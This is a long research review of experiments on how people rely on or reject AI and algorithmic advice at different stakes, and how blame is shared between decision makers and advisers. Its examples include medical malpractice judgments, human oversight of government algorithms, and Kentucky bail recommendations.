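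A better explanation is that people could check the advice in some tasks and not in others. Higher stakes give people a reason to think harder, but that helps only if thinking can reveal which answer is right. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person who doubts the chatbot can add up the two prices and see that 10 cents is wrong. In the film experiments, some people remembered the scene and could compare the AI's answer with their memory. The hotel reviews gave participants almost nothing to check the advice against. Participants did no better than chance, and some said they had guessed because they couldn't find any relevant clues. If these people had thought harder about a review, they would probably have taken longer and still guessed.

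The invented diseases fall in between. Participants had a tutorial with labelled symptoms, so they could in principle count them. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were better at resisting wrong advice, but that relationship disappeared when the stakes were higher. Perhaps the pressure made people doubt their own count and use the extra time to talk themselves into the AI's answer. With 52 participants, the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

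The payment rules are a competing explanation. In the film and reasoning experiments, the amount of money riding on each answer didn't depend on how the person had done so far. In the other two, the cost of the next mistake depended on how many the person had already made. In Johnson's higher-stakes group, the first 4 mistakes out of 40 were free. If the bonus shrank evenly, each of the next 6 cost 75 pence, and any after that cost nothing. Following an AI that was wrong 12 times could therefore lose someone the whole bonus. Someone who suspected that the bonus was already lost, or who couldn't work out what a mistake would cost, had less reason to question the AI on the next picture.

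These two explanations are hard to separate because the same experiments had checkable answers and paid a fixed amount for each one. A researcher could separate them by paying 10 cents per answer for hotel reviews, or by offering a bonus with a cut-off for reasoning problems. If the payment rule is what matters, paying per answer for hotel reviews should reduce overreliance even though people cannot check the advice. If checking is what matters, this change should make little difference.

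Whether people ask for advice or simply see it seems less important. Participants asked for advice in the reasoning experiment and in two of the film experiments, while Haduong and Smith, like Johnson, showed it to everyone. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether this difference could explain the pattern. In their last experiment, Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. Money at stake still raised the share of right answers among the people who saw it from 7% to 14%, and the share of declined questions from 1% to 7%. When people had to ask, the corresponding increases were from 11% to 16% and from 2% to 8%.

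Study 4 also shows that having money at stake makes people more likely to override advice, as well as less likely to ask for it. Participants saw the advice without requesting it, so those with money at stake must have overridden it more often. The comparison between the version where people had to ask for advice and the one where they were simply shown it is less certain, because these were separate experiments with different participants. That comparison also applies only to advice that is almost always wrong.

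The size of the stakes may also explain the different results, but the experiments show no consistent pattern by size. The largest sum, £4.50, was associated with more overreliance, and the smallest, 10 cents per question, with less. The tasks also differed, so this does not show that larger sums make people rely on AI more. Testing that would require an experiment that offers several amounts for the same questions, including sums that people would seriously mind losing.

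### Nobody to answer to

In every experiment in the table, the decision maker bore the cost of a mistake. No real patient or customer depended on the answers, and nobody had to justify an answer to a manager, a court or a relative. Johnson described the disease to one group as life-threatening, but the creatures at risk were imaginary. Marcoccia and colleagues note that larger stakes, or risks to a person's reputation, might have had a different effect.

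These conditions remove most of the reasons for sharing responsibility with an adviser. Anonymous online participants have no colleagues to criticise them, and they can't recover part of a lost bonus from an AI system. They might still regret a mistake less if the AI had made the same one, but none of the experiments in the table measured regret or asked people how responsible they felt. A rise or fall in reliance when money is at stake is therefore only weak evidence about whether people are sharing responsibility.

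The payments also differed from situations in which blame makes deference attractive, because a wrong answer cost participants the same whether they had followed the AI or overruled it. In the earlier calculation, a decision maker accepted worse advisers because she was penalized less for errors made on advice. When the penalty is equal, the calculation predicts that higher stakes should bring people closer to following whoever is more likely to be right. The reasoning experiment fits that prediction reasonably well, though the feedback may explain much of its result. Johnson's experiment does not fit it. To test whether people follow AI advice to avoid blame, researchers would have to penalize mistakes less when participants had followed the AI, or let another person see who had followed it and decide how much to blame them.

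## Do people prefer a human adviser to an algorithm when much is at stake?

Participants who rejected the AI's advice on film details or imaginary diseases could rely only on their own judgment. Outside the laboratory, people can often ask another person. A manager can hire a consultant instead of using forecasting software, and a patient can wait to see a doctor instead of asking a chatbot. Higher stakes may therefore change whom people defer to as well as how much.

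Algorithm aversion means choosing a human over an algorithm known to perform better. If people do this mainly when an error would be serious, they get less accurate advice on the decisions where accuracy matters most. Those decisions can then be worse even if people defer to advice as much as before.

### The same odds in six settings

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that offers a service. Each student read about one of six services and chose whether a specialised algorithm or human experts should carry it out. The algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, and they drew a playing card to determine whether it did. Choosing the experts therefore reduced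 a student's expected pay by 40 cents, whichever service they read about.

Before choosing, students rated how serious the decision was on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average rating of seriousness | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
| Selecting recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 39% |
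| Matching people on a dating site | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

In the three most serious settings, 49.3% of students chose the experts, compared with 29.2% in the other three (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected students to think harder about serious decisions and so notice that the algorithm was more likely to succeed. They call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people rejected the better option most often where failure would do the most harm. In this experiment, the difference in expected success was small because the experts and the algorithm had similar success rates. Given their choices, students could expect to succeed in 65% of the serious cases and 67% of the others.

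The main weakness is that the six services differ in more than seriousness. Software already produced most weather forecasts in 2020, when the students took part, but few people had ridden in a driverless car. Assessing a criminal case also raises moral questions that choosing a recipe doesn't.

Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out such differences by testing all ten ways of dividing six services into two groups of three. Only the division by seriousness gave a p-value below 0.05. Dividing the services by how common automation already was gave p = 0.056, and dividing them by how much they depend on human skills such as empathy made no difference. But this method can't separate seriousness from anything else that divides the services the same way. The three serious services are also the ones where a mistake can injure or imprison someone, so moral discomfort with machines would produce the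 same grouping.

Filiz and colleagues also ran a regression on students' own ratings of seriousness. For each extra point, the share choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). They argue that this result holds regardless of the setting. But many of the students who gave low ratings had read about the weather, so the regression has the same problem. A better check would compare students who read about the same service but disagreed about how serious it was.

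### One decision with two sets of consequences

A later experiment varied only the consequences of a decision. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) asked 150 students to imagine managing a large company that needed outside advice on a complex decision. They could follow an experienced, highly respected management consultant, who succeeded in 60 out of 100 such cases, or a specialised computer program, which succeeded in 70. Half of the students read that the outcome would barely affect the company's profits, while the others read that failure would cut profits dramatically and threaten the company's survival.

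| | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| All students who chose the consultant | 13 of 75 (17.3%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) |
| Business students | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 17 of 47 (36.2%) |
| Other students | 7 of 23 (30.4%) | 6 of 28 (21.4%) |

The preference for the human again rose with the stakes, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Among all students, the p-value was 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 13-percentage-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 27, so the true effect could be negligible or quite large.

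Among business students alone, the difference was clearer (p = 0.008). Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students may have been more familiar with business decisions. But their hypothesis was about students in general, and looking at subgroups after an uncertain overall result makes a chance finding more likely. Subtracting the business students from the total leaves 51 others, who showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. This could easily be chance in such a small group, but it is a reason not to rely on the business students' result alone.

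Most students chose the program even when the company's survival was at stake, so the experiment shows, at most, that serious consequences increased the minority who did not choose it.

The company was fictional, and every student earned €1 for a successful decision whichever version they read. Choosing the consultant cost them 10 cents in expected pay. Filiz and colleagues say it would make no sense to vary the pay when each student sees only one version, because students would not notice the difference. This seems too strong, since a student can tell that €50 is a lot without seeing a €1 reward, and Johnson paid different bonuses to different groups in his experiment on invented diseases. Filiz and colleagues propose giving both decisions to the same students, with higher pay for the serious one.

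### When people can lose their own money

The same four researchers and the economist Kilian Bizer had already run an experiment with something closer to a real loss, reported in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024). Participants first completed 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. One group earned €5 in cash, then made an investment decision that could cost them €3 of it. The other group earned €2 and could gain another €3. Both groups chose between an automated investment adviser with a 70% chance of a good outcome and a human expert with a 60% chance.

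Everyone ended up with either €2 or €5, and expected pay was €4.10 with the automated adviser and €3.80 with the expert. Bizer and colleagues had hoped that the threat of a loss would make people more willing to use the better adviser, but it made them less willing. Because the sums were the same in both groups, the result reflects whether people see an outcome as a loss or as a missed gain, and doesn't show that they avoid algorithms more when larger sums are at stake.

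In the company experiment, students in the version with serious consequences read about a dramatic loss and a possible bankruptcy, while the corresponding gain was described only as "significant". They may have been reacting to the threat of a loss as well as to the size of the stakes. However, Bizer and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues in which presenting outcomes as gains or losses affected trust in human recommendations but not in those from a computer.

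### Mixed results from other researchers

All three experiments come from overlapping teams, so it matters whether other researchers find the same pattern. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments with over 56,000 participants and report that people seem less willing to trust algorithms when the stakes are higher. They mainly studied how trust in algorithms varies with whether a task seems objective (dependent on measurable facts) or subjective. In one experiment, advertisements for dating advice drew clicks from 2.1% of people when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%.

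These results fit poorly with the idea that seriousness matters most. Bad financial advice can cost someone their savings, yet people were far more reluctant to take dating advice than financial advice from an algorithm. But the students in the 2023 experiment were happy to leave matchmaking to an algorithm. They knew how often it succeeded and earned money when it did, whereas people who saw the advertisements had to guess which adviser was better. Some apparent aversion in everyday life may therefore be a belief that the algorithm is worse, which is sometimes correct.

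Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, found that the severity of a mistake had no general effect on how differently people reacted to humans and algorithms. They analysed answers from 709 people who read about John, a man wrongly refused a job or a mortgage by either a human or an algorithm. The harm to John was more severe in some versions than in others. Participants found the mistake less acceptable when an algorithm had made it, and they were readier to stop using the algorithm than to fire the human. The difference between reactions to the human and to the algorithm depended detectably on severity on only one of nine measures. People were less keen to retrain the human when the harm was severe.

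Renier's participants judged an error that had already happened and had no adviser to choose, so this is a different question from the one Filiz and colleagues asked. People might be equally annoyed by an algorithm's small and large mistakes but still avoid algorithms when a large mistake is possible. But the result is evidence against one simple explanation, that people prefer humans for serious decisions because they find algorithmic errors especially intolerable when the harm is great.

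Newer studies of how people judge advice don't settle whether they prefer a human adviser when much is at stake. Nguyen reports an online experiment in which 120 adults trusted automated decisions less when they perceived more risk and humans had less control. Their trust ratings don't show whom they would have asked instead. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions, varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and found no systematic preference for the human answers.

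In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults financial advice with the same facts and recommendations but in different styles. Participants said they were somewhat more willing to rely on advice written in the style of a financial planner than in the more neutral style of an AI assistant. They preferred the planner's style even when the advice carried no label. Some of the preference for human advisers may therefore come from how they explain things. The scenarios included higher and lower stakes, but Kapadia and colleagues did not design the study to measure the effect of the stakes.

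### Why might people turn to a human?

A consultant can take some of the blame for a failure in a way that a computer program perhaps can't. This would fit the delegation experiments, in which participants handed choices only to people who could take responsibility for them. Renier and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, who suggested that patients prefer medical recommendations from humans partly because it is easier to shift responsibility to a human.

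The company experiment is compatible with this explanation, as an invented example shows. Suppose a student would pay €5 to avoid the blame for a failure after using the program, and €2.50 after using the consultant. The program fails 30% of the time and the consultant 40%, so she expects blame worth €1.50 with the program and €1.00 with the consultant. Choosing the consultant saves her 50 cents of blame and costs her 10 cents in expected pay. If the consequences were minor and the blame were worth 50 cents with the program and 25 cents with the consultant, choosing him would save her 5 cents of blame. That is less than the 10 cents she would lose in pay, so she would choose the program.

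As in the earlier calculation of shared blame, she switches only because the blame grows while something else stays fixed, in this case her pay. Keeping pay the same in both versions may therefore have helped produce the effect, even though it looks like a careful control.

Other explanations fit the result just as well. A student might doubt that the program was really right 70% of the time, particularly for a decision she found hard to imagine a computer making, while knowing that the random draw paid out at the stated rates. She might then take the extra 10 cents when little depended on the decision, but give them up to do what seemed best for the company when it might collapse. Neither experiment by Filiz and colleagues measured whether students believed the success rates or felt responsible for the outcome. The company was also imaginary, so students could only imagine its customers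 or shareholders blaming them.

People may also feel that serious decisions call for human judgment. In research described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels found that people preferred humans for decisions they considered morally relevant. They expected a human to consider fairness and judge each case individually. This could explain much of the difference between criminal files and weather forecasts. It explains less of the difference in the company experiment, because the decision was the same in both versions, although employees would also have lost their jobs in a bankruptcy.

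Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite older research by Shaffer and colleagues in which people preferred doctors who made medical decisions without consulting an algorithm. This suggests that wanting someone to blame isn't the whole explanation, since patients can still blame a doctor who uses an algorithm. They may think that a good doctor shouldn't need the help, or that the algorithm will miss something about them.

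Unfamiliarity with the technology probably contributed to the 2023 results. Students chose human experts 47% of the time for the three services where automation was less established and 32% for the others. In the company experiment, the program was equally unfamiliar in both versions, so unfamiliarity could explain the difference between them only if people worry more about an unfamiliar program when a failure would be serious.

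Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the company experiment with minor and serious consequences and changing one other feature at a time. The table shows how each change should affect the extra preference for the human in the serious version.

| Change | If people want to share blame | If the decision seems to need human judgment | If people distrust the program |
|---|---|---|---|
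| The human expert is anonymous and can't be held responsible | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |
| The instructions describe the decision as a matter of calculation | Stays | Shrinks | May shrink |
| Participants first watch the program succeed in 70% of many cases | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |

Making the human anonymous is a cleaner test of blame than having a software company promise to pay for its program's failures, because the promise might also convince people that the program works. Some evidence suggests that the description of a task affects reliance. When Castelo and colleagues told participants that share prices depend on feelings and intuition, reliance on an algorithm's forecast was 0.22 on their measure, compared with 0.41 when participants were told that prices depend on numerical indicators. The difference almost disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms can compose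 music and recognise emotions.

The consequences would also have to be real. A failure could cut a charity donation by 10 cents in one version and €50 in the other, with the participant's own pay rising in proportion. If people still turned to the less accurate human more often in the €50 version, the fixed reward could no longer explain that choice.

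## Who gets blamed when advice is followed or ignored?

People who choose an adviser so that they can share the blame are predicting, perhaps wrongly, that others will judge them less harshly if things go badly. A manager who hires a consultant may expect her shareholders to be more forgiving if the plan fails, and a doctor who follows a risk calculator may expect the same from a court.

Suppose a doctor gets advice from an AI system and either follows it or overrides it. Four things can happen.

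| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed it | Good outcome. She may have to share the credit. | Bad outcome. She can point to the advice. |
| She overrode it | Bad outcome. Critics can say that she had the right answer in front of her. | Good outcome. She can take the credit. |

If patients and courts blame a doctor more for overriding correct advice than for following wrong advice, she has a reason to defer too much, as in the earlier example of shared blame. If nobody ever blamed her for following wrong advice, deferring would protect her from blame, however bad the advice was. But observers could instead blame people more for trusting a machine than for trusting their own judgment.

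### Passing the decision to someone else

People can shift blame by handing over a decision completely. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave A and player B 9 points each and the two receivers 1 point each. A could also leave the choice to B. One receiver could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

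In another version, A could leave the choice to a die instead of to B. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A left the choice to B | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after A left the choice to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Players seem to have anticipated this. When receivers could punish, 56% of A players left the choice to B, compared with 17% when they could not. A players could expect 5.93 points from delegating, compared with 4.80 from choosing the fair split and 4.73 from the unfair one. When another group played ten rounds, receivers continued to spare A, and A players delegated more often in the second half (66%) than in the first (53%).

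Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that firms may hire management consultants for the same reason, even though consultants only advise. But their experiment gives little support for extending the result to advice, because receivers mainly punished whoever made the final choice. Someone who takes advice still makes that choice herself, as B did.

In the version with the die, the die produced the unfair split 40% of the time, about as often as the B players chose it. But leaving the choice to the die reduced A's punishment by only about a third compared with choosing the unfair split directly, whereas leaving it to a person reduced it by more than two thirds. An AI system may therefore offer less protection from blame than a human adviser if people see it as something like a die.

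The receivers were also punishing greed. A and B both gained from the unfair split, and neither had made a mistake. People may take quite a different view of a doctor who tried to help her patient.

### More credit than blame for advisers

*Other-serving bias in advice-taking* (Palmeira, Spassova and Keh, 2015) reports five studies of how decision makers divide responsibility between themselves and an adviser. Decision makers held the adviser more responsible when things went well than when they went badly, and held themselves more responsible when things went badly. This is the opposite of the usual tendency to take credit for good outcomes and blame others for bad ones.

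Palmeira and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. If a recommended share rises, the investor feels that the adviser knew it would, and so gives him more of the credit. If the share falls, the investor has no similar feeling that the adviser was in control.

This finding is bad news for decision makers who hope an adviser will absorb the blame, because the adviser's share of responsibility is smallest when they most want him to have it. He may still take some of the blame, though. The finding also covers only how decision makers see their own responsibility, and their critics may divide the blame differently.

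Observers treat AI assistants similarly. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked people to judge drivers whose cars had a warning system. Participants split responsibility between the driver and the system if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical. They gave the AI system more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver had one. The pattern was the same for spoken warnings and for warnings the driver could feel.

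People apparently don't treat an AI system quite like a die, although Longin's participants still saw both kinds of warning system as mere tools. A little of the blame may therefore shift from the user to the AI system.

### When a doctor rejects an AI system's advice

Courts decide malpractice cases partly by asking whether a reasonable doctor could have acted as the defendant did, and having given standard care is usually the safest defense. The legal scholar Nicholson Price and colleagues therefore warned in 2019, HealthExec reports, that doctors take a legal risk when they reject an AI system's advice to give standard care or follow its advice to depart from it. On this view, a doctor should give standard care whatever the system recommends.

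In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with American adults as potential jurors. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard dose of a drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose.

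The treatment harmed the patient in every version of the experiment, whether the doctor had accepted wrong advice or rejected advice that Tobia and colleagues treat as having been right. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies less risk of liability.

| Dose the patient received | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
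|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Participants' ratings were 0.68 points higher for standard care, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Matching the AI's recommendation had a larger effect, adding 1.22 points for either dose.

The doctor therefore did better to accept the advice in both cases. Accepting a standard recommendation earned 1.90 points more than rejecting it, a large effect (1.14 standard deviations). Accepting a nonstandard one earned 0.54 points more, a small effect (0.31 standard deviations). This contradicts the prediction that doctors can protect themselves by refusing unusual advice. The advantage of accepting over rejecting would make deference the safe course.

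Tobia and colleagues analyzed responses from 1,356 of the 2,060 people who finished the survey. They excluded the rest, mainly for failing a comprehension check. The remaining groups ranged from 284 to 401 people, which suggests that some versions were harder to follow than others. Excluding the people who failed could have distorted the comparison if they would have answered differently, but the researchers found similar results when they included everyone.

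### A smaller gap three years later

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from German university hospitals. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

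The table shows how much higher participants rated a doctor who accepted the advice than one who rejected it.

| Who judged the doctor | When the AI recommended the standard dose | When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
| American adults, 2023 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| German physicians | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| German adults | 0.51 | −0.14 |

The last three figures in the right-hand column could easily be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that participants judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equally, meaning that any difference is smaller than half a standard deviation. For the physicians, a difference of more than half a point could still count as equal by this definition.

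They also conclude that the American result has held up over time. The direction is the same, but the gap for standard advice shrank by more than 60%. Among patients who received the same dose, the AI's agreement improved the doctor's rating by 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the improvement in 2020. Americans may have become more sceptical of AI advice, though the new survey also worded the question slightly differently.

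The asymmetry is fairly consistent when an AI system recommends standard care, and weak or absent when it doesn't. A doctor who rejects standard advice goes against both the system and normal practice. When the advice is nonstandard, accepting it means departing from normal practice, and she can follow her own judgment at little or no extra legal risk. German physicians came closest to treating the AI's recommendation as sufficient justification, since they rated a doctor who accepted nonstandard advice as highly as one who accepted standard advice.

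These ratings also don't translate directly into verdicts. Only one average in the two experiments, the 3.87 for rejecting standard advice in 2020, fell below the midpoint of the scale. Most participants seem to have found even the lower-rated decisions fairly reasonable.

### Missing what the AI found

Every doctor in those two experiments had an AI system, so the results can't show whether following advice protects a doctor or rejecting it exposes her. Michael Bernstein and colleagues added a comparison without AI in an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Mock jurors read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed finding. One group of 652 read about a bleed in the brain and another of 682 about a missed cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses,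 who's at fault?*

The figures below are for the brain bleed, which the radiologist missed in every version.

| What jurors read about the AI system | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the radiologist had no AI) | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and only 1% of its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

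The radiologist fared considerably worse with jurors after overriding a correct AI warning than when no AI was used. Agreeing with an AI that had also missed the bleed made little difference, and 2 Minute Medicine reports that jurors were as likely to side with the radiologist in that case as when no AI was used. With about 130 jurors per version, the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect of following wrong advice, but the evidence of a penalty for overriding correct advice is clearer.

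Jurors had a fair reason to be harsher when the AI system found the bleed, because its warning is evidence that the bleed was visible and that a careful radiologist would have seen it. So the jurors may have been judging how hard the scan was to read, rather than acting on a belief that doctors should obey AI systems.

The same reasoning could explain why the 1% error rate helped the radiologist. That rate makes a system look very reliable, so if even that system missed the bleed, jurors may have concluded that almost anyone would have. Bernstein suggests instead that jurors are more sympathetic once they learn that AI makes mistakes. That explanation better fits another version of the case, in which jurors learned that half of the system's warnings were false alarms and became more lenient towards a radiologist who had dismissed a correct one.

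### The choice a radiologist actually faces

A radiologist already knows what the system found when she decides whether to agree with it, so the gap between 50% and 75% does not describe a choice she has to make.

Suppose an AI flags a bleed on a scan that a radiologist thinks is normal. If she dismisses a correct warning, most jurors will side against her. If she accepts a false one, the patient may have unnecessary tests or go without a drug that would have helped. Bernstein and colleagues did not ask jurors about accepting a false warning. That mistake probably leads to fewer lawsuits than dismissing a correct one, which would make accepting the warning the safer choice for her.

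Now suppose the system has found nothing and she suspects a bleed. If she defers to it and is wrong, her legal risk is about the same as if she had no AI, so she has no strong legal reason to accept the reassurance. The results therefore suggest that fear of blame pushes radiologists towards accepting warnings rather than AI advice in general. The lopsided penalties in McLaughlin and Spiess's model have a similar effect.

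Grayson Baird, who worked on these experiments, thinks the pressure to agree with AI is already too strong. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because an error made against its advice will count against them. Patients then suffer anxiety and undergo unnecessary follow-up tests.

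But the penalty depends on how the radiologist worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team gave 282 mock jurors the case in which the system had correctly flagged the bleed. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she looked both before and after seeing it.

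The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment. Reading the scan independently seems to have removed most of the penalty, although she still overrode a correct warning and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Jurors apparently considered how she reached her decision as well as whether she followed the AI. The experiment can't show whether they were swayed by the extra reading or by her forming a view before seeing the AI's result.

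A real trial would give jurors much more to consider than a short description. Each side would present its own expert, and the two might disagree about whether to trust the AI. Most malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

### When the person who checks takes the blame

An organisation that buys an AI system may be able to blame an error on the doctor who used it, much as the doctor may be able to blame the system. Many governments now require a person to check an algorithm's decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents that require or recommend such checks, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. For example, Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews the result.

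Green argues that these rules assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. The rules therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to use. When the system harms someone, the agency using it and the company that sold it can blame the employee who approved the decision.

The delegation experiment shows how this could work. The agency is like player A, who delegated the choice, and the employee is like player B, who made it and received most of the punishment. The comparison is imperfect because B was free to choose the fair split, while an employee who can't see what is wrong with a recommendation has much less control over the result.

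The jury experiments fit Green's argument in one respect. Half the jurors sided against the radiologist even when the AI system had made the same mistake, so the system's mistake gave her little protection. But jurors judged only the radiologist, and they might have been more lenient towards her if they could also have held the hospital or the manufacturer responsible.

In *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?"), Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022) describe a similar problem inside organisations. Employees seldom decide whether their employer adopts an algorithmic system. Once it is adopted, they often have to handle more cases in the same time and assess recommendations from a system they don't fully understand. They have less influence over decisions but remain responsible for them.

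Adensamer and colleagues propose that an employee's responsibility should never exceed her practical power to decide. Someone who isn't allowed to override the system, or can't get its faults corrected, should not bear the final responsibility for what it does.

Bartling and Fischbacher measure a person's responsibility by how much her action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose an official has four minutes to review each of a system's decisions, and people in her position miss 95% of its errors. When she approves a wrong decision, she raises the chance that the error gets through from 95% to 100%, so by this measure she bears very little responsibility. If she had enough time to catch half of the errors, approving one would raise that chance from 50% to 100%, and her responsibility would be much greater.

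Many doctors expect to carry the responsibility when they use AI. Medical Economics (2025) reports that surgeons in one study generally accepted that they remained responsible, though some wanted to share responsibility if they had followed the system's instructions properly. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The management researcher Shefali Patil objects, in Medical Economics, that doctors have to interpret flawlessly a technology that even its creators can't fully explain.

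### Why someone close to the case should still answer for it

Removing responsibility from the person who checks would make it harder for a harmed patient or applicant to know whom to challenge. Managers, developers, testers and auditors may all have contributed to a bad decision, and each can blame the others. Adensamer and colleagues sympathise with the employees, but acknowledge that it is frustrating and sometimes dangerous for people when they can't find out who is responsible for a decision about them.

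The person who checks may also have information that neither the system nor anyone at the software company has, such as what a patient said that morning. If she will never have to answer for the result, she has less reason to use it. In several experiments on automation bias, people who expected to justify their performance guarded better against a faulty aid.

These arguments are compatible with Green's if different parties answer for different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a city ranks applicants for public housing with an algorithm that wrongly counts each child in shared custody as half a person. Adensamer and colleagues call a fault that runs through every decision "wholesale" bias, as opposed to the "retail" bias of one official's choices. An official reviewing one application can't reasonably be expected to discover the fault, so the city and the developer should answer for it. But if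 an applicant encloses an eviction notice and the official approves a low ranking without reading it, the official is responsible for the mistake. Green doesn't want to leave such decisions entirely to algorithms either. He wants agencies to show that human reviewers can do their job before relying on them.

It is less clear whether observers would divide the blame in this way. The experiment *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* compared three ways of dividing a fictional legal decision between a person and an AI system. But the researchers simultaneously changed what the system did, how much authority the person had and how easily the person could intervene. They would have to change only the reviewer's power to override the system to test whether people blame her less when she has no real power to do so.

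## What happens in courts, clinics and welfare offices?

Judges, child welfare workers and hospital doctors can hurt people by making a mistake, which few participants in the experiments so far could do. They may also have to answer for the mistake to voters, supervisors or a patient's family. If people follow advice in order to share responsibility, we should expect them to do so at work as well as in the laboratory.

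Researchers can rarely assign advice at random in these settings, so they compare decisions before and after a rule changed, or on either side of a cutoff, or they study a period when a system accidentally gave wrong advice.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee phones a judge, who takes a few minutes to decide how the defendant can leave jail before trial. The judge can demand money for release. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calls the decision not to demand it "lenient bail". From March 2011 the state used a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or being rearrested. Judges could hear whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the number of points.

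In June 2011 a new state law recommended lenient bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, and a two-word reason such as "flight risk" was enough.

The law did not change the checklist, so a judge who already knew that a defendant was a moderate risk learned nothing new about him from the recommendation. Albright uses this to compare two theories. If judges treat advice purely as information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions. If following a recommendation protects a judge's reputation when a released defendant commits a crime, judges should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants.

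The judges became more lenient. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

| Defendants | Lenient bail before the recommendation | Increase relative to high-risk defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 15 points |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10 points |
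| Score of 0, arrested for a minor offence | 66% | 15 points |

The last row matters because the law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, and some judges may not have asked for it before. A judge hardly needs a checklist to know that the risk is low when someone is arrested for a minor offence and has no criminal record or other risk factor. Judges still became more lenient towards these defendants.

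Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, who are very similar. After the law, judges gave lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often to those just below. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges respond to the word "high". The recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants just above the line who got lenient bail.

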